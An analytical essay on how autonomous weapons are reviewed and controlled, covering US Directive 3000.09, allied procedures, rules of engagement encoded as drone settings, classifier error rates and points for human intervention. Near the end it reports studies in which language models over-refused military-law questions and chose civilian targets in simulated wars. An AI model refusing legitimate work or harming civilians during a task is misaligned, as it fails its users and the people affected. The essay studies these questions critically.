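A modified weapon must go through both stages of senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from before, and if the difference takes it outside what the officials approved. Retraining Lantern therefore doesn't automatically require a new senior review.

Whether a new use needs another review can therefore depend on how broadly the weapon was first approved. If the officials approved Lantern for "rocket launchers in open country", using it against supply trucks would require a new review, but approval for "military vehicles" might already cover them. This gives developers an incentive to ask for broad approval, while reviewers who want to see the weapon again have a reason to keep the approval narrow.

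Smaller changes still require tests of the weapon's critical safety features, with automated tools where feasible. If the software gains a new operating state, roughly a new condition the weapon can be in, it needs additional tests designed for that state. The Congressional Research Service interprets this requirement as covering changes that result from machine learning.

The netting update will probably go through new testing but no new senior review, because the targets and terrain are the same. I think that's about right, provided the tests include trailers under tarpaulins. The legal rules are stricter on paper, because the services must also conduct legal reviews of intended modifications. But a lawyer who receives a new version every two weeks can't repeat the full review each time. In practice, the lawyer will probably have to approve a range of changes in advance, such as retraining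 on the same kinds of target, and look closely only at changes outside that range.

Reprogramming and retesting a weapon quickly is partly a matter of safety. If Lantern starts attacking trailers, its developers need to be able to correct it within days, which is why the department requires weapons to be quick to reprogram. If testing the fix took three months, units would have to either fly a drone with a known fault or ground it.

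### Skipping the senior review

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The vice chairman and the three under secretaries, who would otherwise conduct the review, are the officials who may request a waiver.

A waiver lifts only the requirement for senior approval. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality are in other parts of the directive, and the waiver clause doesn't mention them. If the Army used Lantern in war under a waiver, it would still have to test the weapon realistically and review its legality, but the urgency that justified the waiver could shorten both steps. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to notify Congress when it grants a waiver.

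### What critics say about the American procedure

When the department reissued the directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers, the secrecy of the reviews and the exclusion of some agencies from the policy. It also noted that the new text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will", which suggests only that something is certain to happen. An unnamed Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the change wasn't intentional and followed the department's style guide. That is believable, and I doubt the verb matters much, because the directive is an internal order either way and its force depends on whether superiors insist on compliance.

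The complaint about other agencies is harder to answer, because the directive binds only the Department of Defense. The CIA, which has carried out its own drone strikes, could use an autonomous weapon without going through this review. The Pentagon can't fix that by rewriting its policy, because it doesn't run the CIA. A president could require a similar review for the intelligence agencies, but the unclassified text of the White House memorandum, which covers them, contains no such requirement.

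The department and its critics are partly talking about different things when they discuss secrecy. The Department of Defense's 2023 announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, called the department a "transparent global leader" in establishing responsible policies. The policy and its flowchart are public. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters that he wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to have a common understanding of the directive (Breaking Defense, 2023).

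The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many weapons have gone through the senior review or whether any have failed, but the law entitles Congress's defence committees to a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

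Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the Pentagon announced that Lantern had passed, and for which uses, an enemy would learn what to hide from it. But a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal very little to an enemy, and it would show whether the review ever stops a weapon. If every weapon passes, either developers anticipate objections very well or reviewers raise few of them.

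The 2023 text clarified how to get a review. Before it, an analyst told Breaking Defense, a developer might not have known whom to approach or how to start. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor" and said the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House order set a deadline of 3 September for an updated directive, but in early December there was still no public sign of a new version. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, treated the 2023 text as the one in force. Brandi Vincent's December report on the Pentagon's newest plans for autonomous warfare doesn't mention a replacement. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but notifying them doesn't make the text public, so a new version may exist that few people have seen.

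The order gives the Pentagon reasons both to loosen the review and to tighten it. The White House wants agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test rigorously. The order gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Another clause would help with the retraining problem by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, Lantern's manufacturer could not quietly send out a new model.

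The department must now also review the directive every year. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though Horowitz's remark suggests that the old cycle was ten years. Annual review suits a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each defence secretary a yearly opportunity to weaken the rules.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a June letter obtained by DefenseScoop that rushing weapons into service with weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also try to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military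 to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

Horowitz's argument is strongest for errors that hurt the user. No commander wants a drone that attacks its own side or misses the enemy, so there will be pressure to fix those faults whatever the directive requires. That pressure is much weaker when a drone reliably hits enemy launchers but occasionally also destroys a farm trailer with someone in it, so formal review matters most for errors of this kind.

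There are already signs of pressure on reviewers in a related area, weapons that shoot down drones. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected memo, issued on 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews go to the department's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser. The corrected memo also drops a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review", but a footnote says the edits remove references to a particular legal post, so they don't show that Hegseth abolished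 the review.

Delay is a risk when drones are flying over bases, and it makes sense to measure it. But many of these weapons are supervised defences against objects, which are exempt from the senior review, so the legal and safety reviews are most of the scrutiny they get. A reviewer who rejects a weapon now triggers a report to a task force whose job is to field it. If the memo also required reviewers to record the risk of approving a weapon, the incentives would be more balanced.

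The updated directive should also name the planned Autonomous Warfare Command among the organisations that must submit weapons for review, as it already names Special Operations Command, if the new command can develop and buy its own drones. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and its planners aim to have it operating in an initial form by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

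### Britain, Japan and Australia

Three American allies, all parties to Additional Protocol I, have built their procedures differently. The United States applies extra scrutiny to weapons that can select targets, while Britain applies it to weapons that use artificial intelligence. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's in-house think tank, carry out Britain's Article 36 reviews. A separate rulebook from November 2024, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, covers AI across the ministry. It requires each of the ministry's main parts to appoint a senior officer who answers for responsible AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

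JSP 936 therefore covers software that only recommends targets to an officer, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But an older autonomous weapon such as the Harpy, which attacks radars, may not count as AI. In Britain it would mainly have to pass the ordinary legal review and safety testing, whereas in the United States its autonomy alone could mean that the senior officials must review it.

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk by how much the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive power. A high-risk project must then pass a legal and policy review and a technical review. Japan's policy is not to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, so a project can fail for its autonomy alone. The American directive has no such rule, and Horowitz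 stressed in 2023 that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The Japanese procedure can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent much money building it. But because the guidelines are for research and development, they are less help when a unit wants to retrain a drone two years after delivery.

Australia's approval step for autonomous weapons is less distinct. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that applies to military force in general, with layers made up of design, testing, the Article 36 review, training, rules of engagement, targeting procedures and evaluation after an operation. This suits autonomous weapons quite well, because no reviewer can foresee every place a commander might send one. The weakness is that everyone can assume another layer will catch the problem, and some layers may not be ready. The Cove,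 the Australian Army's professional development site, has published an article with five draft procedures for units on AI targeting, to prompt work that the formal doctrine process has yet to release. Under this approach, a drone like Lantern could pass its legal review and orders could still forbid a commander to launch it at a particular village, but only if somebody has written those orders.

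## How can rules of engagement bind a weapon that picks its own targets?

Rules of engagement can include an order that forbids launching a drone at a particular village. These rules were written for people, who can ask what an order means and notice when it no longer fits the situation. Lantern, the imagined drone that hunts rocket launchers, can do neither, so someone has to turn each rule into a list, a map or a number before the drone takes off. If that is impossible, the rule has to restrict the launch instead.

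### How the rules work among people

Governments usually keep the rules for real operations secret, so the best public guide is a template. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of rules that any country can adapt. Many entries contain the word "SPECIFY" in capitals, where planners must fill in an area, a group or a kind of weapon, which is already close to choosing a software setting.

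National authorities approve the rules of engagement, or an organisation such as the United Nations approves them with national agreement. Operations staff usually draft the rules with help from a legal adviser, who checks that they are lawful and fit the mission's political mandate. The rules can be stricter than the law of war, often for political reasons, but never looser. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, calls them "the commanders' tools for regulating the use of force" and notes that international law is not their only basis. American forces start from a standing set, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), which was still current when the handbook came out.

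Commanders can tighten the rules of engagement for their subordinates but can't loosen them. A higher authority can "retain" a rule, which then has no effect until a named commander activates it, perhaps for one attack or for a set period. If the rules don't mention an action, commanders working from the Sanremo template must assume they may not take it, except in self-defence.

Soldiers may fire on people because of who they are or what they do. In an armed conflict, the authorities can declare an enemy force hostile. Soldiers may then attack its members without waiting for a threat, except those who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise protected. Soldiers may generally fire on other people only in response to a *hostile act*, which is an attack, or *hostile intent*, which is the threat of an imminent attack.

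Militaries also need to know what they are shooting at, which they call positive identification. Under the Sanremo template, planners can require someone to see the target, or require agreement among a set number of sources, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the target's flight path.

Three orders cover much of the rules of engagement for air-defence crews, as paraphrased by Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer, in The Strategy Bridge. Under "weapons hold", a crew fires only when fired upon. Under "weapons tight", it fires only at targets it has positively identified as enemy. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Michelson suggests giving ground robots similar settings, which commanders would adjust for the mission and the number of civilians nearby.

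The idea is attractive because crews already understand the orders, but "free" would transfer badly because it makes every unknown object a target. That can be reasonable in closed airspace, where friendly aircraft answer an electronic challenge, but not on the ground, where a civilian vehicle such as a farmer's truck doesn't answer one. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so "free" would be unlawful for a drone searching almost any inhabited area. Lantern would need at least "tight", and somebody would have to define how much evidence counts as positive identification.

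### From rules to settings

Engineers began building such limits into weapons long before modern AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes this history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. American autonomous weapons compared what they detected with a library of approved targets and attacked only what matched. Designers also limited how large an area the weapons could search and for how long.

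The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, shows how the choice of location can protect civilians and friendly forces. It listened for the sound of hostile submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a match. The mine could not identify civilian objects, but there were none that deep, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

Lantern would fly over populated areas, so it would need more settings. The table pairs rules from the Sanremo template with possible versions of them for the drone.

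| Rule for people | Version for Lantern | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack declared hostile forces | Target class: certain models of rocket launcher | Whether everything in that class is a lawful target here |
| Only within a specified area | A boundary that the drone may not cross | Where to draw it, and who lives inside |
| Only for a specified period | A time at which permission expires | How long the intelligence will stay accurate |
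| Identify targets by specified means | A confidence threshold, or two sensors that must agree | How many mistakes are acceptable |
| Attack on specified property prohibited | No-strike zones around hospitals, schools and shelters | Whether the map is up to date |
| Limits on the force allowed | A maximum number of attacks | When the mission needs a fresh look |
| Rule retained by a senior commander | Autonomous mode locked until that commander releases it | Whether to release it |

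Each setting depends on equipment that can fail. A boundary works only if the drone can tell where it is, which is harder if the enemy jams satellite navigation. A no-strike zone protects a hospital but not an ambulance on the road. If the drone can't sense something, such as whether today is market day, the rule has to bind the crew instead, for example by forbidding them to launch before the market closes.

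*Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, recommends rules of engagement for AI because they are specific and concrete yet flexible. This flexibility lets an officer shrink a search area within a minute when refugees appear on a road, but also enlarge it just as fast when the drones aren't finding enough launchers. The retained rule is a good protection against hasty enlargement. If only a brigade commander can enlarge the area, a frustrated crew can't do it, and an investigator will know whom to ask.

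### A mission with 520 vehicles

The confidence threshold is the setting people are most likely to misunderstand. Suppose Lantern drones search an area with 20 rocket launchers and 500 other vehicles. The classifier, the software that separates launchers from other vehicles, seems very accurate because in tests it detected 95% of launchers and mistook only 1% of other vehicles for launchers.

On average, the classifier will nominate 19 of the 20 launchers for attack, along with 5 of the 500 other vehicles (1%). About one in five of its 24 nominations will therefore be wrong, even though it performs as well as it did in testing. There are 25 times as many other vehicles as launchers, so a small error rate produces a lot of errors.

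The share of wrong nominations therefore depends on the area as well as on the software, as these variations show.

| Mission | Launchers | Other vehicles | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original area | 20 | 500 | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| Tighter area | 18 | 100 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| Wider area | 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Original area after the launchers leave | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
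| Original area, stricter threshold (detects 80%, mistakes 0.2%) | 20 | 500 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

In the tighter area, the planners leave out a busy road and a town, along with two launchers parked there. They give up about two correct nominations to avoid four wrong ones, which looks worthwhile. The stricter threshold avoids about as many errors but misses one more launcher. Planners should probably combine the two.

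American engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the mission's duration grew. Their worry makes sense because a larger search area would include many more trucks that the weapon could attack by mistake, but might not include any more launchers.

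The drones' nominations also become less accurate as they destroy more of the launchers. If they destroy all 24 nominated vehicles and then make a second sweep, only 1 launcher and 495 other vehicles remain. If the classifier's mistakes are random, the second sweep will produce about one correct nomination and five wrong ones. A limit on the number of attacks handles this problem quite well, because someone must then decide whether a second sweep is worthwhile.

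The maximum also limits the damage if the test results are wrong. If the local trucks look unusually like launchers and the classifier mistakes 10% of them for launchers, it will nominate 50 trucks along with the 19 launchers. A limit of 24 attacks would stop the drones after they had hit roughly 17 trucks, which is still a terrible result but much better than hitting 50.

Attacking a wrongly nominated target can still be lawful. Some of the 500 vehicles may be army trucks, which the force may lawfully attack even though the drone was looking for something else. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand distinction when they conclude that unreliable target recognition violates it. That's fair, because the law has never required soldiers to be free of error. But a commander who expects to hit five vehicles by mistake still has to count their probable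 drivers and passengers when judging proportionality, and take feasible precautions, such as shrinking the area.

A commander who had signed the calculation could also hardly claim afterwards that the destruction of a farm truck was unforeseeable. If the mistakes are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that the classifier nominates at least one wrong vehicle in the original area, which is close to the near certainty that judges at the International Criminal Court look for. Launching would not automatically be a crime, since the law permits some expected civilian harm.

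In autonomous mode, each nomination becomes an attack. A person could check the nominations first if there were time and a working radio link, though people miss errors too. Human crews also misidentify targets when they work without a classifier. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification, mostly by human operators, led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused. That figure doesn't measure how often a human crew would pick the wrong vehicle in this area, so the military would have to test crews on the same 520 vehicles to find out.

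### Rules that resist translation

*Hostile intent* may be the hardest rule to write as a setting. Cole and colleagues define it by capability and intention, and warn that no checklist of indicators can establish it. Their examples of indicators include aiming a weapon, coming within firing range and directing a radar at someone. Software could detect several of these, but it would struggle with exceptions, such as a man who carries a rifle to guard his sheep or a car that speeds towards a checkpoint because it has bad brakes.

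Soldiers often test people's intentions by shouting, signalling, putting up a barrier or firing a warning shot, and watching the response. Lantern can't speak and has only one warhead, so it can't do much of this.

The United States has already tried to identify enemies from patterns of behaviour, in "signature strikes" on people whose names the attackers didn't know. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper by a US Army colonel on a War College fellowship at Duke University, treats these strikes as a warning for autonomous weapons, because a civilian can fit the pattern and outsiders can't examine secret criteria. The comparison is useful even though people approved the strikes. If trained analysts with hours of video found such patterns unreliable, a drone with a few seconds of video is unlikely to do better.

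A military can avoid much of the problem by giving Lantern no authority to act on hostile intent. Self-defence rules exist mainly to keep people alive, and nobody is on board. If someone aims a rifle at Lantern, the worst outcome is losing a drone. This does not work for an automatic gun that guards a crowded base, where waiting for the first shot could get people killed. The military could still limit such a gun to incoming missiles and drones, and let the guards decide how to respond to people who approach.

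*Surrender* is difficult for a different reason, because a launcher's crew can surrender but the launcher can't. If the crew climb out, raise their hands and start walking away, they are protected, but the launcher remains a lawful target. To apply the rule, the drone would have to notice the people, interpret their gestures and work out whether the explosion would reach them. An enemy could also fake the gesture to save the launcher. Feigning surrender to lure an enemy into a trap is illegal, but some may still do it.

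One cautious substitute is to forbid an attack whenever the camera detects a person on foot within, say, 100 metres. This would protect crews still fighting as well as those surrendering, so the military would have to forgo some lawful attacks. No such substitute exists for drones that hunt people, like those Ukraine reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar, because the people they target are the ones who may surrender. Probably no present setting could protect them reliably.

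Proportionality is difficult because the scene can change after someone has made the judgment. Cole and colleagues provide an eleven-step checklist for attacks. Some steps suit software, such as checking whether the target is on a no-strike list. Others require a person to weigh the military advantage "in current circumstances" or to look for another target that would put fewer civilians at risk. Even the last step, which permits the attack, includes an instruction to keep monitoring and to reassess if anything changes.

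Suppose a launcher is in an empty field when Lantern takes off, but has stopped next to a bus by the time the drone arrives. A person would ask how many passengers are on the bus, how dangerous this launcher is and whether the attack can wait until the bus leaves. These considerations can't be measured in a common unit, and the drone has no information about most of them.

Stricter rules are easier to automate than the legal test. Cole and colleagues note that commanders can forbid attacks that would foreseeably cause any collateral damage, or that would probably hurt a specified number of people. Software can apply a rule such as "Do not attack if another vehicle is within 100 metres", which would keep the bus safe. However, an enemy who learns the rule will park next to buses, and the rule doesn't protect people the camera can't see, such as a family indoors. But an enemy who hides behind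 civilians can defeat a careful human crew in much the same way.

People can also change how they attack. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, then an American air force general, recalls commanding the task force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. When Iraqi forces put air-defence weapons next to protected sites, Deptula ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. Lantern can't change its warhead in the air, so planners have to choose one that suits the place in the search area where an explosion would do the most unintended harm, or exclude that place from the search.

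### When the tanks scatter

Because the scene can change, it also matters a great deal how a commander describes a target. In Just Security's example, the attack begins as a semi-autonomous one, but the tank formation breaks up before the drones arrive. If their search for single tanks then leads to a violation of the law, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether or how the commander who approved the original attack could be responsible.

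The tanks remain lawful targets after they scatter, unless their crews have surrendered, but the judgment behind the commander's approval is out of date. The commander saw a column on an open road and concluded that few civilians were near it. Nobody has made that judgment about the farmyards where the tanks are now hiding, or considered how many tractors are in the area.

The search area also grows quickly. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 5 kilometres in 10 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. Doubling the delay to 20 minutes quadruples the area to about 314 square kilometres, and wrong nominations are likely to rise with it. Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem in the early 1980s with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which CNAS describes as searching an area based on how far the target ship could have sailed since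 launch. That was easier to justify at sea than it would be among villages, although there are civilian ships too.

A commander could settle most of this in the original order. The order might allow the drones to attack the formation only while at least six tanks remain within 500 metres of one another, and require the drones to return or crash harmlessly if the group has broken up. That keeps the target specific, and software can check the distances. But it may also let the tanks, which presumably scattered to avoid being hit, escape.

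If the commander wants the drones to pursue the tanks, the order should explicitly permit attacks on any tank of this model within 3 kilometres of the last sighting for the next 15 minutes, but never within 200 metres of a house. Because this order authorises an autonomous attack, the weapon would need whatever approval autonomous use requires, and the commander would have to assess the whole area within that radius, not one stretch of road. A vague order that covers both cases is the worst choice, because the commander gets the freedom of an autonomous attack while appearing to have selected every target.

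### Two proposals for the battlefield

CNAS and Bell both want limits on area and time and insist that commanders remain responsible for what the weapon does. They disagree about how much freedom the weapon should have within those limits.

Work's seven principles for CNAS start from the human decision to attack. A responsible chain of command sets the objectives, the rules of engagement and any further limits. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must have enough information about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. After launch, the weapon may finish the attack within those limits without further supervision. If it appears not to be working as intended, commanders must act, and any unintended attack on noncombatants must be investigated.

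Work opposes a general requirement that someone be able to stop the weapon at every step. Work's example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. Each munition would need a person watching it, and a commander without enough people might use unguided bombs instead, which could kill more civilians. This is a good argument against imposing the requirement on every step of every weapon, but it is weaker for Lantern, which may circle for an hour before it attacks.

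Bell would tighten the controls as autonomy increases. At the lowest level, a person authorises every attack. At the middle level, the weapon may attack within limits that operators set and supervise, under "clear, restrictive, and digitally encoded rules of engagement". At the highest level, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further input, and Bell wants a strong presumption against using it. Bell calls the middle level "semi-autonomous", but under the American definition many such weapons would be operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

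Work and Bell differ on what Lantern should do if it lost its radio link. Work's principles would let the drone carry on, provided the commander had understood the risks and set suitable bounds. Bell says it should usually not attack, but would allow exceptions for situations that commanders had examined and programmed in advance, with tight limits on place and time and a fail-safe such as returning to base or switching itself off.

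Bell's default is better, mainly because a crew that wants Lantern to attack without a link has to justify that case beforehand. Under Work's principles, the same crew might treat a lost link as just another part of the mission. But Work's demand for information about performance is more useful than Bell's demand for systems that can explain their decisions. An explanation that the drone attacked because it saw a launch tube may be clear and still be wrong. A commander deciding whether to launch would learn much more from knowing that five of 24 nominations were wrong.

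Neither author sets an acceptable error rate or explains how to encode a rule such as proportionality. Bell mentions digitally encoded rules but gives little further detail. The limits on place and time are still a reasonable start.

### Rules written into software

The most ambitious proposal for encoding the rules is the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. After a robot decided to fire, this software component would check the proposed attack against encoded laws of war and rules of engagement, and block the weapon from firing if the attack broke them.

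Deptula thinks programmers can write targeting algorithms that comply with the law and, like Heller, expects machines to be steadier than tired soldiers. That steadiness is a real advantage. But Deptula goes too far in arguing that, because autonomous weapons can by definition select targets, they are not indiscriminate. A weapon can select targets very badly, and using such a weapon among civilians may well be indiscriminate.

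Arkin's idea depended on people writing the rules as explicit logic. With large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, people could instead give a system the rules in ordinary English. Researchers have begun to test whether such models have learned the rules and whether they follow them.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models' average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%. They did best on well-structured rules, such as those for identifying targets, and worse on questions that required weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. A few models sometimes refused to answer, seemingly because terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered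 their civilian safety filters, but no model refused more than 2% of the questions.

These scores measure knowledge more than judgment. In one sample question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The two wrong options are that any civilian death makes an attack illegal and that civilians have no protection at all. A model can answer correctly by recognising the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues warn that a strong score does not show readiness for autonomous use. Most of the models they tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well score higher.

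Simulations come closer to testing conduct. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 90 simulated crises in which the models chose targets over several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%, even though GPT-4o also shared the top score in the multiple-choice test. These were off-the-shelf models in a simulated war, and a military could train and restrict its own much more carefully. Still, GPT-4o's results are a good reason not to accept a written exam as proof that a model will follow its orders.

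Neither test is much use for judging the image classifier in a drone like Lantern, which doesn't read rules. They matter more for planning software that proposes targets to a headquarters. For such software, Johns and colleagues suggest a separate model that checks proposals against doctrine, flags doubtful ones and passes them to a person. This model is quite similar to Arkin's governor and has the same weakness. If the camera software labels a farm trailer a rocket launcher, a checker that receives only the word "launcher" will find that the attack complies with every rule. To catch the mistake, the checker would need its own evidence about the vehicle, such as an image from a different sensor.

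## At which points must a human be able to intervene?

A person who looked at the camera image might also recognize the farm trailer, if the operation leaves time to look. Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify when this check should happen, so a military has to choose its own intervention points. It also has to choose what the weapon does if the person doesn't respond, perhaps because the radio link has failed or they are still busy with an earlier target.

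### One operation, in order

The table follows a flight by the imagined drone Lantern. The times are assumptions, and another weapon would need different ones.

| Point | Who decides | What that person must know | Time available | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Commander, with legal advice | Who lives in the search area and how often the drone is wrong | Hours or days | Nothing launches |
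| Activation | Commander, through the launch crew | Whether the plan still fits the situation on the ground | Minutes | The drone stays locked |
| Target nomination | Reviewer | What the object is and what is near it | About a minute, or longer if the drone can circle | No attack |
| Attack | Operator | Whether anything has changed since the approval | Seconds | The drone attacks, unless the approval has expired |
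| Abort | Operator | That something is wrong, and where the drone can safely go | Seconds | The attack continues |
| Shutdown | Commander | Whether one error points to a fault in every drone | Minutes | The drones stop when their time limit runs out |

Planning matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle. In a 2021 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that users of autonomous weapons decide to apply force further in advance, based on assumptions about what the situation will be when the weapon attacks. These users may not know the exact target, place or time. The law does not settle how early a commander may make the legal judgments, but in practice that depends on how long the assumptions stay true, which could be days for an evacuated plain and less than an hour for a road with a market on it.

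Software is also moving into planning. Just Security describes the company Scale AI's vision of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. A commander who approves such a plan without much thought, and then launches a drone that nobody can contact, has exercised very little judgment at any point in the operation.

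At *activation*, somebody has to compare the plan with the latest information. The crew also needs to know whether this is its last chance to stop the attack. A crew that expects the drone to require another approval before it attacks will probably launch it more readily. The Department of Defense helps by requiring a display that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself.

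At *target nomination*, the reviewer sees only what the software displays. The reviewer can reject a trailer mislabelled as a launcher, but can't notice a bus that the software didn't display. This is a good reason to take seriously CSIS's argument that target-selecting software should count as part of the weapon. The reviewer also has to be human. As Human Rights Watch noticed, the 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. If an AI agent approved the nominations, the weapon would still be attacking without an operator's intervention.

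Lantern does not attack without approval, but once approved it goes ahead unless someone calls it off. The *abort* order is therefore a veto, and it works only if it arrives in time. If Lantern dives from a kilometre away at 50 metres a second, it hits the target in 20 seconds. If it needs 200 metres to pull out of the dive, an abort order is useless in the last 4 seconds. That leaves the operator 16 seconds, minus any delay in the video, to see a problem, decide and press the button. The drone still carries its warhead after an abort, so the planners must choose in advance where it will go.

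The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which allows some damage first. Such damage is hard to avoid with a gun that fires bursts at incoming missiles, but this would be a poor standard for a drone whose first attack may be on a family's truck.

*Shutdown* goes further than an abort because it ends the mission for every drone. If one Lantern attacks a trailer, others running the same software may do so too, and whoever sees the first mistake needs a quick way to stop them all. The department's AI principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective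 action as needed. A drone that cuts its own radio link probably could not meet either standard in flight. Its timer and boundary work the same way whether or not it is behaving badly, although the Pentagon could argue that they deactivate it in time.

### Judgment or control?

Under the American standard, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it, and the services must certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgment. Before formal development, senior officials check that the design allows this in the "planning and employment processes" they expect. Judgment during planning can therefore count, and the standard doesn't require anyone to approve each target.

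The rival standard is "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting it in 2013 as a legal requirement for every individual attack, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for a scientists' group that campaigns on robotic weapons. It has no agreed definition either. Bell offers one of the fuller versions:

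- Commanders and operators understand the surroundings and the weapon's limits.
- Operators can see why the weapon does what it does.
- People can override its decisions or abort the mission in time.
- The weapon behaves predictably and reliably in a range of situations.
- A clear command structure keeps humans responsible for the results.

The two standards differ most clearly on whether people must be able to intervene in time. People can exercise judgment about an attack the evening before, but controlling it usually means being able to change what happens. The Dutch government, however, has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack. On that reading, a drone that nobody can contact after launch may still count as under meaningful control, and the two standards are almost the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the Dutch view is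 too permissive, especially for weapons that look for targets of opportunity among civilians.

Austria, Brazil and Chile have called for meaningful human control. In 2018 Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Russia said it did not doubt the need for human control over the machine. China found the terms "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" rather general and wanted them clarified. Such statements are easy to make, and if Ukraine's investigators are right, eight years later Russia was launching drones at Zaporizhzhia that nobody could contact in flight.

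The United States keeps its standard for human judgment vague on purpose. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement at the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's environment and function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. This argument is reasonable, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town could make a ship's missile defence useless, while a rule loose enough for the ship would permit too much over the town.

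After a bad strike, an investigator who asks whether the commander exercised "appropriate" judgment has nothing to compare the commander's conduct with. Bell thinks this ambiguity creates an unacceptable strategic and ethical risk. But a flexible general standard is compatible with precise rules for each weapon. The officials who approve Lantern could write down who must approve its targets, how long an approval lasts and what happens when the link fails. Other weapons could have different rules.

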